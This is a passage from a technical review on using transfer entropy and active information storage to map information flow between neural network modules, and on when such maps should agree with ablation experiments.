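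*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) measured memory directly by feeding a recurrent language model the same words after two different passages. Any difference in a unit's activity during the shared words had to come from the earlier context, and the number of steps the difference lasted shows how long the unit retained that context. This duration is a useful guide to the history length $k$ that a module might need. The required $k$ can be shorter if the recording includes the module's full state, because the current state may already hold the old information.

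When the full history is too long to use, an analyst can include every tenth past step or add a running average of the target as one extra variable. The average captures slow memory but loses the order of events. Lizier recommends using more than one past step of the source ($l > 1$) when the recorded values only partly reveal its state, as when a single number represents a whole module.

### Recording interval and delay

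Saving activations only every few steps can remove most of the measured transfer. In the copy-or-keep system, recording every second step reduces the TE from 0.31 to 0.05 bits, and every third step to 0.01. By the next recorded step, $Y$ has usually copied a newer value of $X$ that the recording does not contain. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, found the same kind of exponential decay once the recording interval exceeds the delay of the connection. They also found intervals at which a connection becomes almost undetectable, and cases where recording less often makes it easier to detect.

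Skipping time steps in a recording can also make transfer appear between the wrong variables. Let $X$ be fair coin flips, let $Z$ copy $X$ one step late, and let $Y$ copy $Z$ one step late. If the analyst saves every second step, $Y$'s next recorded value equals $X$'s current one. The TE from $X$ to $Y$ is then 1 bit, even when conditioned on $Z$, although $X$ has no direct connection to $Y$. The TE is zero for both real connections, from $X$ to $Z$ and from $Z$ to $Y$.

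A wrong delay has similar effects. To look for influence that takes $u$ steps, one can move the source back in time:

$$TE_{X\to Y}(u) = I\big(Y_{t+1};\, X_{t+1-u}^{(l)} \mid Y_t^{(k)}\big)$$

Wibral, Pampu and colleagues proved in *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays* (2013) that if a connection has a single delay, this quantity is largest at that delay, even if the target also influences the source. For each direction, the analyst can therefore try a range of delays and keep the one with the highest TE.

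The target's past must stay immediately before the state being predicted. Some earlier versions of the formula moved it back along with the source. In the copy-or-keep system, where the true delay is 1, such a version gives 0.05 bits at $u = 2$, while the formula above gives zero. The 0.05 bits are information that had already reached $Y$ a step earlier and that $Y$ had stored.

Runge (2013), in *Comment on Wibral et al. (2013)*, points out that the proof does not extend to a connection with two delays. Attention is a harder case, because a head might read from 10 tokens back in one text and from 200 back in another. A scan over fixed delays spreads that transfer across many values of $u$. Aligning the recordings on the relevant event, such as the appearance of a name, would concentrate it again. Each surrogate has to go through the same scan and contribute its maximum, as in the greedy search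 for sources.

### Checking whether the ranking holds

*Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects* (2016) reports that many published studies chose these settings without testing them. To test them for a module map, the analyst can vary $k$, the delay and the window one at a time and recompute the map after each change. The linear estimator is fast enough to do this for every pair, and a slower estimator can then repeat it for the strongest pairs.

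The TE values will change, so it is more useful to check whether the ranking of module pairs changes too. A rank correlation between each new map and the original measures this. It also helps to list the pairs that enter or leave the top ten, because a high correlation across thousands of weak pairs can hide large changes among the strong ones. If a pair's TE vanishes as $k$ grows, it probably reflected storage or a shared trend.

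The 2022 paper *Robust Causality and False Attribution in Data-Driven Earth Science Discoveries* supports repeating the analysis on subsamples of the data. Its simulations produced false links that passed significance tests. In one system, every false link appeared in fewer than 40% of the subsamples, but in another, one false link appeared in more than half. The choice of subsamples also matters. In the two-module example, every window that covers equal parts of both phases gives the same false 0.09 bits, while a window inside one phase gives zero. If the ranking differs between phases, the analyst should report a separate map for each phase and compare it with ablations applied only during that phase.

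## What has been measured in modular and recurrent networks

Most published studies of transfer entropy and active information storage in neural networks average the two quantities over all modules or connections, then plot how the averages change as one setting of the network changes. The plots show whether the network as a whole stores or transfers more information at one setting than at another. They don't give separate values for individual modules or connections, so ablating one module can't confirm or refute the results.

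### Simulated networks of spiking modules

Mediano and Shanahan (2018), in *Balanced Information Storage and Transfer in Modular Spiking Neural Networks*, simulated 1,000 neurons that communicate by brief pulses called spikes. The network had eight modules of 100 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to spike, and a shared pool of 200 inhibitory neurons, which make others less likely to spike. The inhibitory pool connected to the whole network. They first placed all connections between excitatory neurons within modules, then moved each one, with probability $p$, to a random target in any module. At $p = 0$ none of these connections crossed between modules, and near $p = 1$ their placement was almost independent of the modules.

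They ran 600 of these networks for 200 simulated seconds each, and used the nearest-neighbour estimator with five one-millisecond steps of history and a surrogate correction. The average AIS of a module was highest at low $p$. The conditional TE, averaged over all 56 ordered pairs of modules and conditioned for each pair on the other six modules, peaked at intermediate $p$ and was low at both ends. Mediano and Shanahan describe storage and transfer as balanced near $p = 0.3$, where the size distribution of activity bursts was also closest to that found in brain recordings. The separate peaks are a firmer result than this balance point, which depends partly on the separate scales used to plot the two measures.

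Near $p = 1$, transfer is low because all the modules oscillate together, so the other six already provide whatever information the source could add. At $p = 0$, one module at a time becomes active and silences the rest through the inhibitory neurons. Mediano and Shanahan attribute the low transfer there to the missing excitatory connections, but the modules still affect one another through inhibition. A silenced module usually stays silent, so its own past predicts its next state and the source adds little. Ablating the active module would probably still have a large effect, because it would release the others. Mediano and Shanahan ran no ablations, so nobody has checked this.

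The estimates are also rough. Connections between excitatory neurons had delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds, and a five-millisecond source history directly covers only about a quarter of that range. If each module is represented by one number with five steps of history, every conditional estimate has 41 dimensions, which is a lot for a nearest-neighbour estimator. The peak in transfer entropy may well be real, but its height in bits is less reliable.

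One of their side results is useful for choosing an estimator. They computed the mutual information between pairs of modules with both the nearest-neighbour and the linear-Gaussian method. The results were similar at high $p$, but the linear values were consistently lower at low $p$, where the modules compete, so the linear method alone would have missed part of the dependence there.

In *Optimal interplay between synaptic strengths and network structure enhances activity fluctuations*, Pena, Lima and colleagues (2019) tested whether TE between neurons predicts TE between modules. They started with a network of 131,072 spiking neurons and repeatedly split each module in half, rewiring most of the connections between the two halves to stay within one half. This produced networks of 1 to 512 modules. They recorded each module's firing rate in one-millisecond steps for two seconds, estimated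 the probabilities by smoothing the recorded points, and averaged TE over up to 500 random pairs of modules.

Transfer entropy (TE) between modules was highest with 64 modules, where synaptic strength made little difference. TE between single neurons was highest with 512 modules, or with strong synapses and only one or two modules. Pena and colleagues conclude that neither can be inferred from the other. An analyst therefore can't map TE between modules by averaging a map of TE between neurons.

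The paper explains the peak at 64 modules by saying that nearly independent modules exchange little information, while strongly dependent ones act as a single unit. Module size may also contribute. As the number of modules rises from 2 to 512, each module shrinks from 65,536 neurons to 256, so each firing rate averages over far fewer neurons. With 512 modules, 500 pairs are only about 0.4% of the total.

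Another problem is that the paper's formula uses the source's transition probabilities where TE needs the target's. This may be just a misprint, since a test on two coupled neurons recovered the correct delays. The study included no ablations.

### Where storage ends and transfer begins

In 2019, Li, Han and colleagues reported a similar trade-off in a simulation of the whole brain. They varied the neural gain, which sets how strongly a region's output responds to its input. Storage dominated at low gain, and TE between regions increased at high gain. This intervention changed the gain everywhere at once, so it doesn't test whether any one region affects another as much as the TE between them suggests.

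Whether a network seems to store or transfer information also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Rajpal, Expert and Vasiliauskaitė (2025), in *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks*, simulated random networks in which each unit's next state was a linear function of its own state and its neighbours' states, plus noise. They built a group of three connected units into each network. In the feedforward version, the first unit reached the third both directly and through the second, while in the feedback version the connections formed a loop.

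Rajpal and colleagues estimated TE and AIS at each time step across 10,000 runs. TE was higher in feedforward groups and AIS was higher in feedback groups. They confirmed the difference in TE with 1,000 separate networks. They measured AIS for each group as a whole, so information passed between units within a group counts as storage, though it would count as transfer if the units were measured separately. A high AIS value alone therefore can't show whether a module is holding a value in one place or passing it around internally.

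AIS also depended on the surrounding network. When more of the surrounding connections ran in one direction, AIS rose in feedback groups and in feedforward groups that pointed against that direction, but hardly changed in feedforward groups that pointed with it. Two modules with identical internal wiring can therefore have different AIS because of their position in the network.

As a control, Rajpal and colleagues replaced the three-unit group with two separate connections and measured TE and AIS again. This deliberately changes the wiring, as an ablation does, but it compares measurements from two different networks. It doesn't test whether TE in the intact network predicts how much the units' behaviour changes when a connection is missing.

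### Random recurrent networks with a trained output

An echo state network has random recurrent connections that never change. Training adjusts only a linear output layer that reads the recurrent neurons, so TE and AIS measured in those neurons describe the untrained part of the network. A small disturbance dies out if the recurrent connections are weak (the ordered regime) and grows if they are strong (the chaotic regime). The transition between these regimes is called the edge of chaos.

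Obst and Boedecker describe earlier work by Boedecker and colleagues, which found that both TE and AIS peaked sharply near the edge of chaos on a task of remembering past inputs. They took this to suggest that good performance on the task is associated with a high capacity to store and transfer information.

In *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos*, Matzner (2017) repeated the experiment with about 1,460 random networks of 151 neurons, each driven by random numbers. To locate the edge, Matzner ran two copies of a network that differed by $10^{-12}$ in one neuron and measured the average rate at which they moved apart, the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. The exponent is negative in ordered networks, positive in chaotic ones and about zero at the edge. Both information measures again peaked at the edge.

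Performance didn't exactly follow transfer entropy (TE) and active information storage (AIS). On a task that required the network to predict a nonlinear combination of its last 30 inputs, the best results ended just before TE and AIS peaked, and from there the error rose together with both measures. Matzner found no direct correlation between performance and either measure.

Part of the TE peak may come from the short history, $k = 2$, since a history that is too short inflates TE. Matzner's networks also reproduced old inputs best at the edge, so two steps probably leave out more of a neuron's relevant past there than elsewhere.

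Matzner also removed connections at random, leaving 75 or 30 per neuron. Networks with 30, about a fifth of the full number, performed about as well as full networks with the same $\lambda$. The full networks evidently don't need most of their connections, and TE averaged over all of them doesn't show which ones matter. Matzner didn't test whether the connections with the highest TE matter more, which would have required removing them and comparing the damage with that from random removal.

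The same study used an evolutionary algorithm to design the recurrent connections. The best evolved network had 383 connections and an error of 0.0094 on a memory task, compared with about 23,000 connections and an error of 0.2625 for the best random network. The evolved network's $\lambda$ was −0.27, well into the ordered range and away from where TE and AIS peak in random networks. Matzner plotted TE and AIS only for random networks, so it is unclear whether evolution favoured storage, transfer or neither.

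Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2019), in *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, also found that higher information measures did not always come with better performance. Their network was a chip with 32 physical spiking neurons whose connections changed according to a local rule. Reducing the number of external inputs per neuron brought the network closer to a critical point, where activity neither dies out nor grows without limit. Capacity was greatest near that point by every information measure. Yet the network was best at adding up its last 5 inputs well away from the critical point. Being close to it helped only with harder tasks, such as adding up the last 25.

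Cramer and colleagues also changed the number of external inputs after a network had settled. Once its connections had readjusted, the network reached the same dynamics and performance as one that had used the new number from the start. This is good evidence that the number of inputs affects performance. But changing this number affects the entire network, so the experiment can't show whether a particular neuron with high TE matters more than one with low TE.

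### Networks with trained recurrent connections

*Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* analyzes an untrained chaotic network in which three neurons drive a second group of 100. TE between individual neurons recovered the direction of influence, even though the analysis used only the three driving neurons and three of the driven ones. According to the decomposition, the driving neurons' information about the driven ones was purely synergistic with the driven neurons' own pasts. So TE detected a real influence even though no information simply moved from one neuron to another.

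The paper's small trained networks solved a generalised exclusive-or task. Each network received a point on a plane for one time step and output the point's class ten steps later. The paper measures the information that pairs of recurrent neurons carry about the output at the next step. It does not condition on the output's own past, so the result is neither transfer entropy nor active information storage.

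The analysis revealed a difference that accuracy alone would not show: the networks reached different solutions even though they all had the same architecture and training method. In networks whose single neurons carried much unique information, one neuron could classify a large part of the input space by itself, but no neuron could do this when synergy was high. The paper supports this interpretation by plotting which inputs each neuron responds to. It doesn't report an ablation test, which would be sharper because removing a neuron that classifies many inputs by itself should mainly cause errors on those inputs.

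*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) estimates TE between parts of a fully trained system. Masumori and colleagues trained eight growing neural cellular automata. Each is a grid of cells that all run the same small neural network, and each cell sees only itself and its eight neighbours. Together the cells learned to grow a picture of a lizard and to repair it after damage. Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels, and about 500 cells are alive in the finished picture. A cell skips each update with probability 0.2, and this randomness helps keep TE finite.

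Masumori and colleagues erased a disc of radius 5 every 500 steps and joined the first 20 steps after each of 100 erasures. They sorted each channel's values into eight bins and computed TE between neighbouring cells with $k = 1$. At each cell, they subtracted incoming from outgoing TE and drew an arrow showing the net direction. In undamaged lizards, the arrows pointed mostly outward from a few regions of unusually variable cells. Just after damage, the arrows immediately outside the erased disc pointed inward, and those slightly further away pointed outward. Masumori and colleagues interpret this as local repair combined with a signal that spreads to the rest of the body.

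With eight bins and 2,000 steps, the bias formula from earlier gives about 0.14 bits per estimate, but subtracting one direction from the other removes most of this. The same pattern appeared with 4 and 16 bins, which is reassuring. Other problems remain:

- Each target's past consists of one channel at one step. The cell's other 15 channels also affect what it does next, and a neighbour's activity may partly stand in for them.
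- All the cells go through the same repair at the same time. If the outer cells change slightly before the inner ones, that shared timing alone could make the arrows point inward. Pairing a cell's recording from one repair with its neighbour's from another would show how much of the pattern this explains.
- Every arrow has the same length, so a tiny difference between the two directions looks as important as a large one.

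Masumori and colleagues also intervened by blocking every update of average size 0.01 or less outside a circle around the damage. Repair was significantly worse for circles of radius up to 13, but not at radius 14, where the circle contained about 74% of the live cells. Small updates far from the damage therefore help with repair. But the intervention selected updates by distance and size, regardless of the cells' TE, so it doesn't test whether the TE arrows point in the right direction. Masumori and colleagues treat TE as a description of predictive structure, not as evidence of causal transmission.

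Another experiment in the study disturbed each cell separately and measured the error in the recovered picture. This error correlated at 0.64 with the size of the cell's internal state and at 0.33 with how much that state fluctuated. Regions of high TE tended to coincide with regions of high fluctuation, so TE might also be only a weak guide to which cells matter. Correlating each cell's outgoing TE with its recovery error would test this directly, but the study doesn't report that correlation.

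### From describing networks to designing them

Researchers have used TE to build networks as well as to compare operating conditions. The review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a small network in which TE between neurons determined where to add feedback connections. This network matched the performance of much larger networks without feedback. That shows TE can be useful for design, but feedback placed at random might also have helped. Even if TE clearly beat random placement, that would show only that it finds good places to add connections, not that it predicts the effect of removing existing ones.

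Measurements in larger trained models are scarce. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists routing in modular architectures and influence between recurrent units among the uses of TE in AI, but cites no example of either there. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) describes systematic studies of activation time series during text generation as rare. There appears to be no published module map of a trained mixture-of-experts model or a state-space model, which carries a recurrent state through the text.

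State-space layers and expert routers would both be good candidates, because a state-space layer carries its own state from one step to the next and a router's choice of expert is already discrete, which suits the plug-in estimator. *Compression Through Time* (2026) gets the same advantage in LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, by making their hidden states binary. On some datasets, the entropy of the last recurrent layer first rose and then fell as the network read more of a sequence. For modules of a few binary units, the same recordings would also be enough to estimate TE and AIS, which are different quantities from entropy.

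Several of the studies above changed a network's input, wiring or updates, but none used TE to choose which parts to remove and then measured whether high-TE parts mattered more.

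## Why prediction and intervention can disagree

A module map and a set of ablation effects can differ even when the TE values are exact and the ablations are faultless, because TE measures prediction and ablation measures the effect of a change. For some connections the two numbers must still be equal, and for others one bounds the other. An ablation can refute an entry in the map only in those cases.

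### Setting a variable from outside

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a separate notation for interventions. $P(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ in the cases where $X$ equals $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ is its distribution when someone sets $X$ to $x$. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) explains that the do-operator replaces the mechanism that normally produces $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. If a shared driver is the only connection between $X$ and $Y$, setting $X$ has no effect on $Y$, so $P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y)$.

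Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, used this operator to define interventional information flow. For a source $X$, a target $Y$ and a group $S$ of other variables that the analyst also sets, it is

$$F_{X\to Y \mid do(S)} = \sum_s p(s) \sum_x p(x \mid do(s)) \sum_y p(y \mid do(x,s)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x,s))}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid do(s))\, p(y \mid do(x',s))}$$

The numerator is the probability of $y$ after setting the source to one value, and the denominator is the average of that probability over all the source's values. The result is the mutual information between the target and a randomised source. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2022) gives TE and this flow the same form, a conditional mutual information. TE uses observed probabilities, while the flow uses those that result from setting variables.

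$S$ determines which effect the flow measures. The flow covers every route from source to target if $S$ is empty, and only the direct route if $S$ contains all the other variables. Suppose a source holds two independent fair bits and sends one directly to the target and the other through a third module. The total flow is 2 bits, but setting the third module reduces it to 1 bit.

In the copy-or-keep example, the source is $X_t$, the target is $Y_{t+1}$ and $S$ is $Y_t$. Setting $Y_t$ has no effect on $X_t$, which is still a fair coin flip, so all the probabilities are the same as without the intervention. The flow is therefore 0.31 bits, the same as the TE.

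### When the answers must coincide

The two values agree here because $X$ is independent of everything else that affects $Y$. Ay and Polani give an example where they differ. Modules $X$ and $V$ both copy a third module, and the target copies either $X$ or $V$, chosen at random. When the network runs normally, $X$ and $V$ are always equal, so the conditional information is zero. The flow from $X$ with $V$ set is again 0.31 bits, because an intervention can set $X$ and $V$ to different values. If the target copied only $X$, the flow would be 1 bit but every recording would look the same, so no estimator could distinguish the two networks using recordings alone.

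Lizier and Prokopenko give three conditions under which TE equals the flow:

1. The TE conditions on all the target's other direct causes and on nothing else. From the target's own past, it includes only the states that directly affect the next one.
2. Every combination of values of the source and the other causes occurs in the recording.
3. The source has the same distribution whether the analyst observes the other causes or sets them, so $p(x \mid s) = p(x \mid do(s))$.

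The first condition works because, once all the direct causes are known, it no longer matters how they got their values. The second is necessary because the flow includes combinations that may never arise naturally. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when inflammable material is nearby. If the short circuit and the material never occur together in the recording, TE cannot reveal the link between the short circuit and the fire. The third condition holds when the source is independent of the other causes.

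An ablation must also replace the source with values that follow its normal distribution. Holding $X$ at 0 in the copy-or-keep system does not do this, so it removed a full bit of $Y$'s entropy even though the flow is only 0.31 bits.

When the causes are correlated, TE can still set a lower limit on the effect of an intervention. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, imagine cutting one connection and feeding the open end with independent draws from the source's normal distribution. The source keeps running, and its other targets still receive its real output. They define the strength of the connection as the divergence $D$ between the original distribution and the one after the cut, and prove that

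$$C_{X\to Y} = I(Y; X \mid S) + D\big[P(Y \mid S)\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}(Y \mid S)\big]$$

where $S$ is all the other direct causes of $Y$. The first term is the TE under Lizier and Prokopenko's first condition. The second is never negative, and it is zero when the source is independent of $S$. Fully conditioned TE can therefore understate the effect of cutting a connection but never overstate it. A longer target history doesn't break this rule, because extra conditioning beyond the direct causes can only lower the first term.

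Interventional measures can also disagree with each other. In Ay and Polani's example with $X$ and $V$, the strength that Janzing and colleagues calculate by cutting the connection from $X$ is 0.42 bits, while the information flow is 0.31 bits. They differ because the strength averages over the combinations that normally occur, in which $X$ and $V$ agree, while the flow gives equal weight to combinations in which they differ.

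Janzing and colleagues also describe a case where the flow misses a connection. A gate outputs the exclusive-or of a signal and a copy of that signal, so it always outputs 0. Setting the signal also fixes the copy, so the flow from the copy to the gate is zero. TE into the gate is also zero because its output never changes. But replacing the copy with fresh coin flips at the gate's input makes the output random, and the strength is 1 bit. In a trained network, a module with constant output has zero TE from every source, yet its output may be constant only because two of its inputs cancel.

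### Rule 54

Lizier and Prokopenko tested the difference between prediction and intervention on rule 54, the cellular automaton behind their pairwise and conditional TEs quoted earlier. A cell flips if at least one of its two neighbours is 1 and otherwise keeps its value. They ran 10,000 cells for 600 steps and measured the influence of each cell's left neighbour:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Pairwise TE, $k = 16$ | 0.080 |
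| TE conditioned on the right neighbour, $k = 16$ | 0.193 |
| TE conditioned on the right neighbour, $k = 1$ | 0.521 |
| Interventional information flow | 0.523 |

The flow is about half a bit because the left neighbour matters only when the right one is 0, which happens about half the time. With $k = 1$, the TE conditions on exactly the target's other direct causes, its last state and its right neighbour. The left neighbour is also almost independent of those causes, sharing only 0.01 bits with them, so the two measures are nearly equal. With $k = 16$, the TE also conditions on older states. These help predict the next state even though they do not act on it directly, so the left neighbour adds less information.

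Most of the difference comes from the automaton's regular background, where every cell repeats a cycle of at most four steps. One such cell repeats 0, 0, 1, 1. Its last two states are enough to predict the next one, so the TE from its left neighbour is zero. Yet at one point in the cycle, the cell and both its neighbours are 0, and setting the left neighbour to 1 would change the cell's next state from 0 to 1.

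A binary cell can't produce a four-step cycle alone, because it would have to follow 0 sometimes with 0 and sometimes with 1. The background therefore depends on constant interaction between neighbours, and some of the information a cell seems to store is held by its neighbours and passed back to it.

Travelling patterns, called gliders, show the opposite contrast. Local pairwise TE reached 7.93 bits where a glider interrupted the background's repeating pattern. Local flow never exceeded 1.07 bits and was about as high in the background as in the gliders, because the same update rule applies in both. TE is high where something unexpected arrives, whereas flow depends on whether a change there would have an effect. A trained module with steadily repeating activity could likewise receive little TE from the modules that sustain that activity, even if ablating any one of them would stop it.

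### A closed loop

The same problem can occur with only two modules. Suppose $X$ copies $Y$'s last state and $Y$ copies $X$'s. One starts at 0 and the other at 1, with either arrangement equally likely, so both alternate between 0 and 1. $Y$'s last state predicts its next one exactly, so its AIS is 1 bit and $X$'s last state adds no information. The same is true for $X$, so the TE is zero in both directions.

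If we hold $X$ at 0, $Y$ copies that 0 one step later and stays there, so its entropy and AIS both fall to zero. Ay and Polani give a flow of 1 bit for this system, the largest value possible. They contrast it with two unconnected modules that each invert their own last state. If these also start from opposite values, they produce the same recordings as the first system, with an AIS of 1 bit and a TE of zero, but the flow is zero. Holding $X$ at 0 would then have no effect on $Y$.

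AIS therefore doesn't show where a memory is kept. In the loop, $Y$ has no connection to itself. Each value it holds goes to $X$ and comes back two steps later, so the pair stores the bit. If the analyst treats the pair as one module, its AIS is also 1 bit, and the map shows the storage in the right place.

The flow is 1 bit when the analyst sets only $Y$'s current state. If the analyst also sets $Y$'s previous state, $X$ copies that value and can no longer vary, so the formula gives zero. Janzing and colleagues found the same weakness with the exclusive-or gate.

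The loop's zero TE might seem to be a quirk of perfect copying, so suppose that each copy goes wrong with some probability. With $k = 2$, the values are:

| Copying errors | AIS of $Y$ | TE from $X$ to $Y$ | Flow from $X$ to $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

As copying becomes more reliable, the flow rises steadily, but the TE rises and then falls. In every row, AIS and TE add up to the flow. Everything predictable about $Y$ comes from $X$, but the part that $Y$'s own past also predicts counts as storage. So if two loops in a network differ only in reliability, the map can rank them in the opposite order from the ablations.

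This reversal can happen without feedback. In *When Two Become One*, Chicharro and Ledberg (2012) calculated TE for a one-way connection from a source that switched between 0 and 1 at almost every step. As the target followed the source more closely, TE first rose and then fell, because the target's own past also became a good predictor of its next state.

### Does each module have an effect of its own?

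Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first using interventions to find a target's direct causes, then computing TE from those causes alone to describe the computation. For this second step, they recommend the longest possible target history. They would limit the history to the direct causes only when TE has to replace an impossible intervention, and researchers rarely need such a replacement when studying a trained network. In the loop, interventions would first show that $X$ drives $Y$, and the zero TE would then show that this influence maintains a stored pattern and adds no new information.

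Chicharro and Ledberg doubt that the effect of one module on another always exists as a separate quantity. They study effects that occur while a system runs undisturbed, and they call an effect natural if observing $X = x$ gives the same distribution of $Y$ as setting $X$ to $x$. The two distributions are guaranteed to match if $Y$ does not influence $X$, directly or through other modules, and nothing drives both. When $Y$ does influence $X$, $X$'s activity already reflects what $Y$ did earlier, so no part of the joint behaviour is due to $X$ alone. In their view, conditioning on $Y$'s past does not solve this, because reproducing the normal activity would require setting $X$ according to what $Y$ had done, and the result would no longer be an effect of $X$ alone.

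Their argument undermines the claim that an ablation effect measures how much one module contributes to another when the network runs normally. It doesn't undermine ablation itself, because they accept that interventions have well-defined effects even under feedback. They would use transfer entropy only to test whether a connection exists, not to measure its strength.

Tsur and colleagues give a formula for how far observation and intervention differ under feedback. For two modules with no hidden common cause, they compare the distribution of $Y$'s whole series given an observed series of $X$ with its distribution when someone imposes that series on $X$. The average divergence between the two is

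$$\sum_t I\big(X_t;\, Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1} \mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}\big)$$

This is the TE from $Y$ back to $X$, with full histories, summed over time. The reverse entry in a module map therefore measures how misleading it is to treat an observed series of $X$ as if someone had imposed it. This entry is zero in the copy-or-keep system and 0.21 bits per step in the loop with 10% errors.

*Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) concludes that when this kind of quantity is small, causal effects can be identified reliably without experiments. The perfect loop, where the quantity is zero, shows a limit to that conclusion. The quantity is an average over only the series that $X$ normally produces. Replaying $X$'s usual alternation would leave $Y$ unchanged, but holding $X$ at 0, which never happens naturally, freezes $Y$.

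Chicharro and Ledberg's objection applies to most trained networks, because recurrent networks usually have feedback between modules and a language model's text drives all its modules at once. Their argument is a good reason to treat strongly coupled modules as one unit, as in the loop. It matters less to an analyst who only wants to know what removing a module would do.

### Which disagreements count against a map

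The clearest refutation is a fully conditioned TE that exceeds the effect of cutting the same connection. Janzing and colleagues' theorem rules this out, so the TE estimate, the list of direct causes or the ablation must be wrong. The comparison requires measuring the effect in bits, on the target's next state, with replacement values drawn from the source's usual distribution. Summary statistics of the target can miss the effect. Replacing $X$ with fresh coin flips in the copy-or-keep system leaves $Y$'s entropy and AIS unchanged, but the effect is 0.31 bits by Janzing and colleagues' measure.

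If the source is also independent of the target's other direct causes, and the target history contains only direct causes, the two values must be equal. A difference in either direction is then evidence against the map or the ablation. An analyst can check the whole procedure by creating this situation in a small network, driving one module with random numbers.

A small transfer entropy (TE) with a large ablation effect doesn't necessarily refute the map, because correlated causes, a regular rhythm, a feedback loop or a constant target can each produce this combination. The map would be wrong only if someone took a low TE to mean that the module doesn't matter.

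A large pairwise TE with no ablation effect doesn't refute the TE value either, since a shared driver can make one module an excellent predictor of another. The missing effect is evidence against a claimed connection from one module to the other, unless a duplicate source could have hidden the effect. If the TE remains after conditioning on all the target's other direct causes, a shared driver can't explain it, and the theorem applies.

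An AIS value also remains correct when ablating another module destroys the storage, because AIS measures how well $Y$'s past predicts its future in the intact loop. The ablation shows that $Y$ doesn't keep the memory by itself.

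## Running ablations and scoring agreement

Each TE value in a module map concerns one source, one target and one delay. An ablation that tests it should cut the same connection at the same delay and measure the change in the target's next state. Removing a whole module and measuring task accuracy is easier and more common, but the result combines the module's effects on every other module with how much the task depends on those effects.

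### Cutting one connection

In a recurrent network, the analyst can cut a connection as follows:

1. Run the intact network on inputs that played no part in estimating the map, and save its full state at every step.
2. At one step, replace the source's value only where the target reads it. Every other module receives the real value.
3. Compute the target's next state with the same external input and the same random draws as in the intact run, and record the difference.
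4. Return to the saved state before testing another step, so that the changes don't build up.

Replacing $X$ with a fresh coin flip in the copy-or-keep system changes $Y$'s next value in a quarter of the steps, because $Y$ copies $X$ half the time and the new flip differs from the real one in half of those cases. Under Janzing and colleagues' measure, this effect is the 0.31 bits given earlier. That measure is usually infinite for a deterministic network with continuous values. An analyst who compares only rankings can instead use the mean squared change in the target's state, divided by the target's variance.

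At a delay of one step, the altered value can affect the target module only through the direct connection. At longer delays, its effect can also pass through other modules. Holding those modules at their saved values isolates the direct effect, which suits a comparison with conditional TE. Letting them respond gives the total effect, which is fairer to compare with pairwise TE.

In a transformer, the analyst can subtract the source's contribution from the copy of the residual stream that the target reads, then add the replacement to that copy. If tokens are the time steps, the analyst makes this change only at the earlier token set by the delay.

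Cutting connections one at a time also reveals effects that cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, examined a neuron in a small digit classifier that was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Its routes to the output were individually strong, but some raised the score and others lowered it by about as much, so removing the whole neuron would have made it look unimportant.

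### Locating storage

Testing AIS by ablation requires two separate cuts. To cut a module's self-connections, the analyst replaces its state only where the module itself reads it. To cut its loops through other modules, the analyst replaces its state everywhere else, so that nothing those modules send back depends on it. After each cut, the analyst lets the network run and estimates AIS again.

Three systems from earlier sections give different results when fair coin flips replace the state:

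| System | Intact AIS | Self-connections cut | Loops cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-or-keep, module $Y$ | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Two modules that copy each other | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit that forwards a slowly changing input | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The forwarding unit's AIS remains after both cuts because it comes from the input. A signal that reaches a module by two routes of different lengths can also produce AIS in that module, because the first arrival helps predict the second.

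### Choosing the replacement value

In the earlier example of two identical sources feeding an OR gate, the same connection can look useless or essential depending on what replaces the source's value. Replacing one source with 0 causes no errors. Replacing it with independent fair coin flips makes the output wrong in 25% of steps, when the real value is 0 and the coin gives 1. Replacing it with 1 makes the output always 1, which is wrong in 50% of steps.

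For a comparison with TE, the replacement should be a value that the source produced at another time but in the same phase of the task. This preserves the source's usual distribution, as the theorem of Janzing and colleagues requires. In the OR gate, this means replacing the source's value with a coin flip. The effect is 0.5 bits, although the TE from either source is zero once the other is known.

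Zero ablation has a drawback here because it also removes output that does not affect TE. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into an average and a part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation removes both. A constant output carries no information, so the average does not affect TE. A head with a large, constant output could therefore have a TE of zero and a large effect under zero ablation.

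How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five language models whose average activations were close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing five heads important for arithmetic from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of school maths problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 points with mean ablation.

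The choice of replacement value matters more when the ablation is large. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components identified as necessary for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were values from other inputs. Zeros did better partly because they also removed components that had been working against the prediction.

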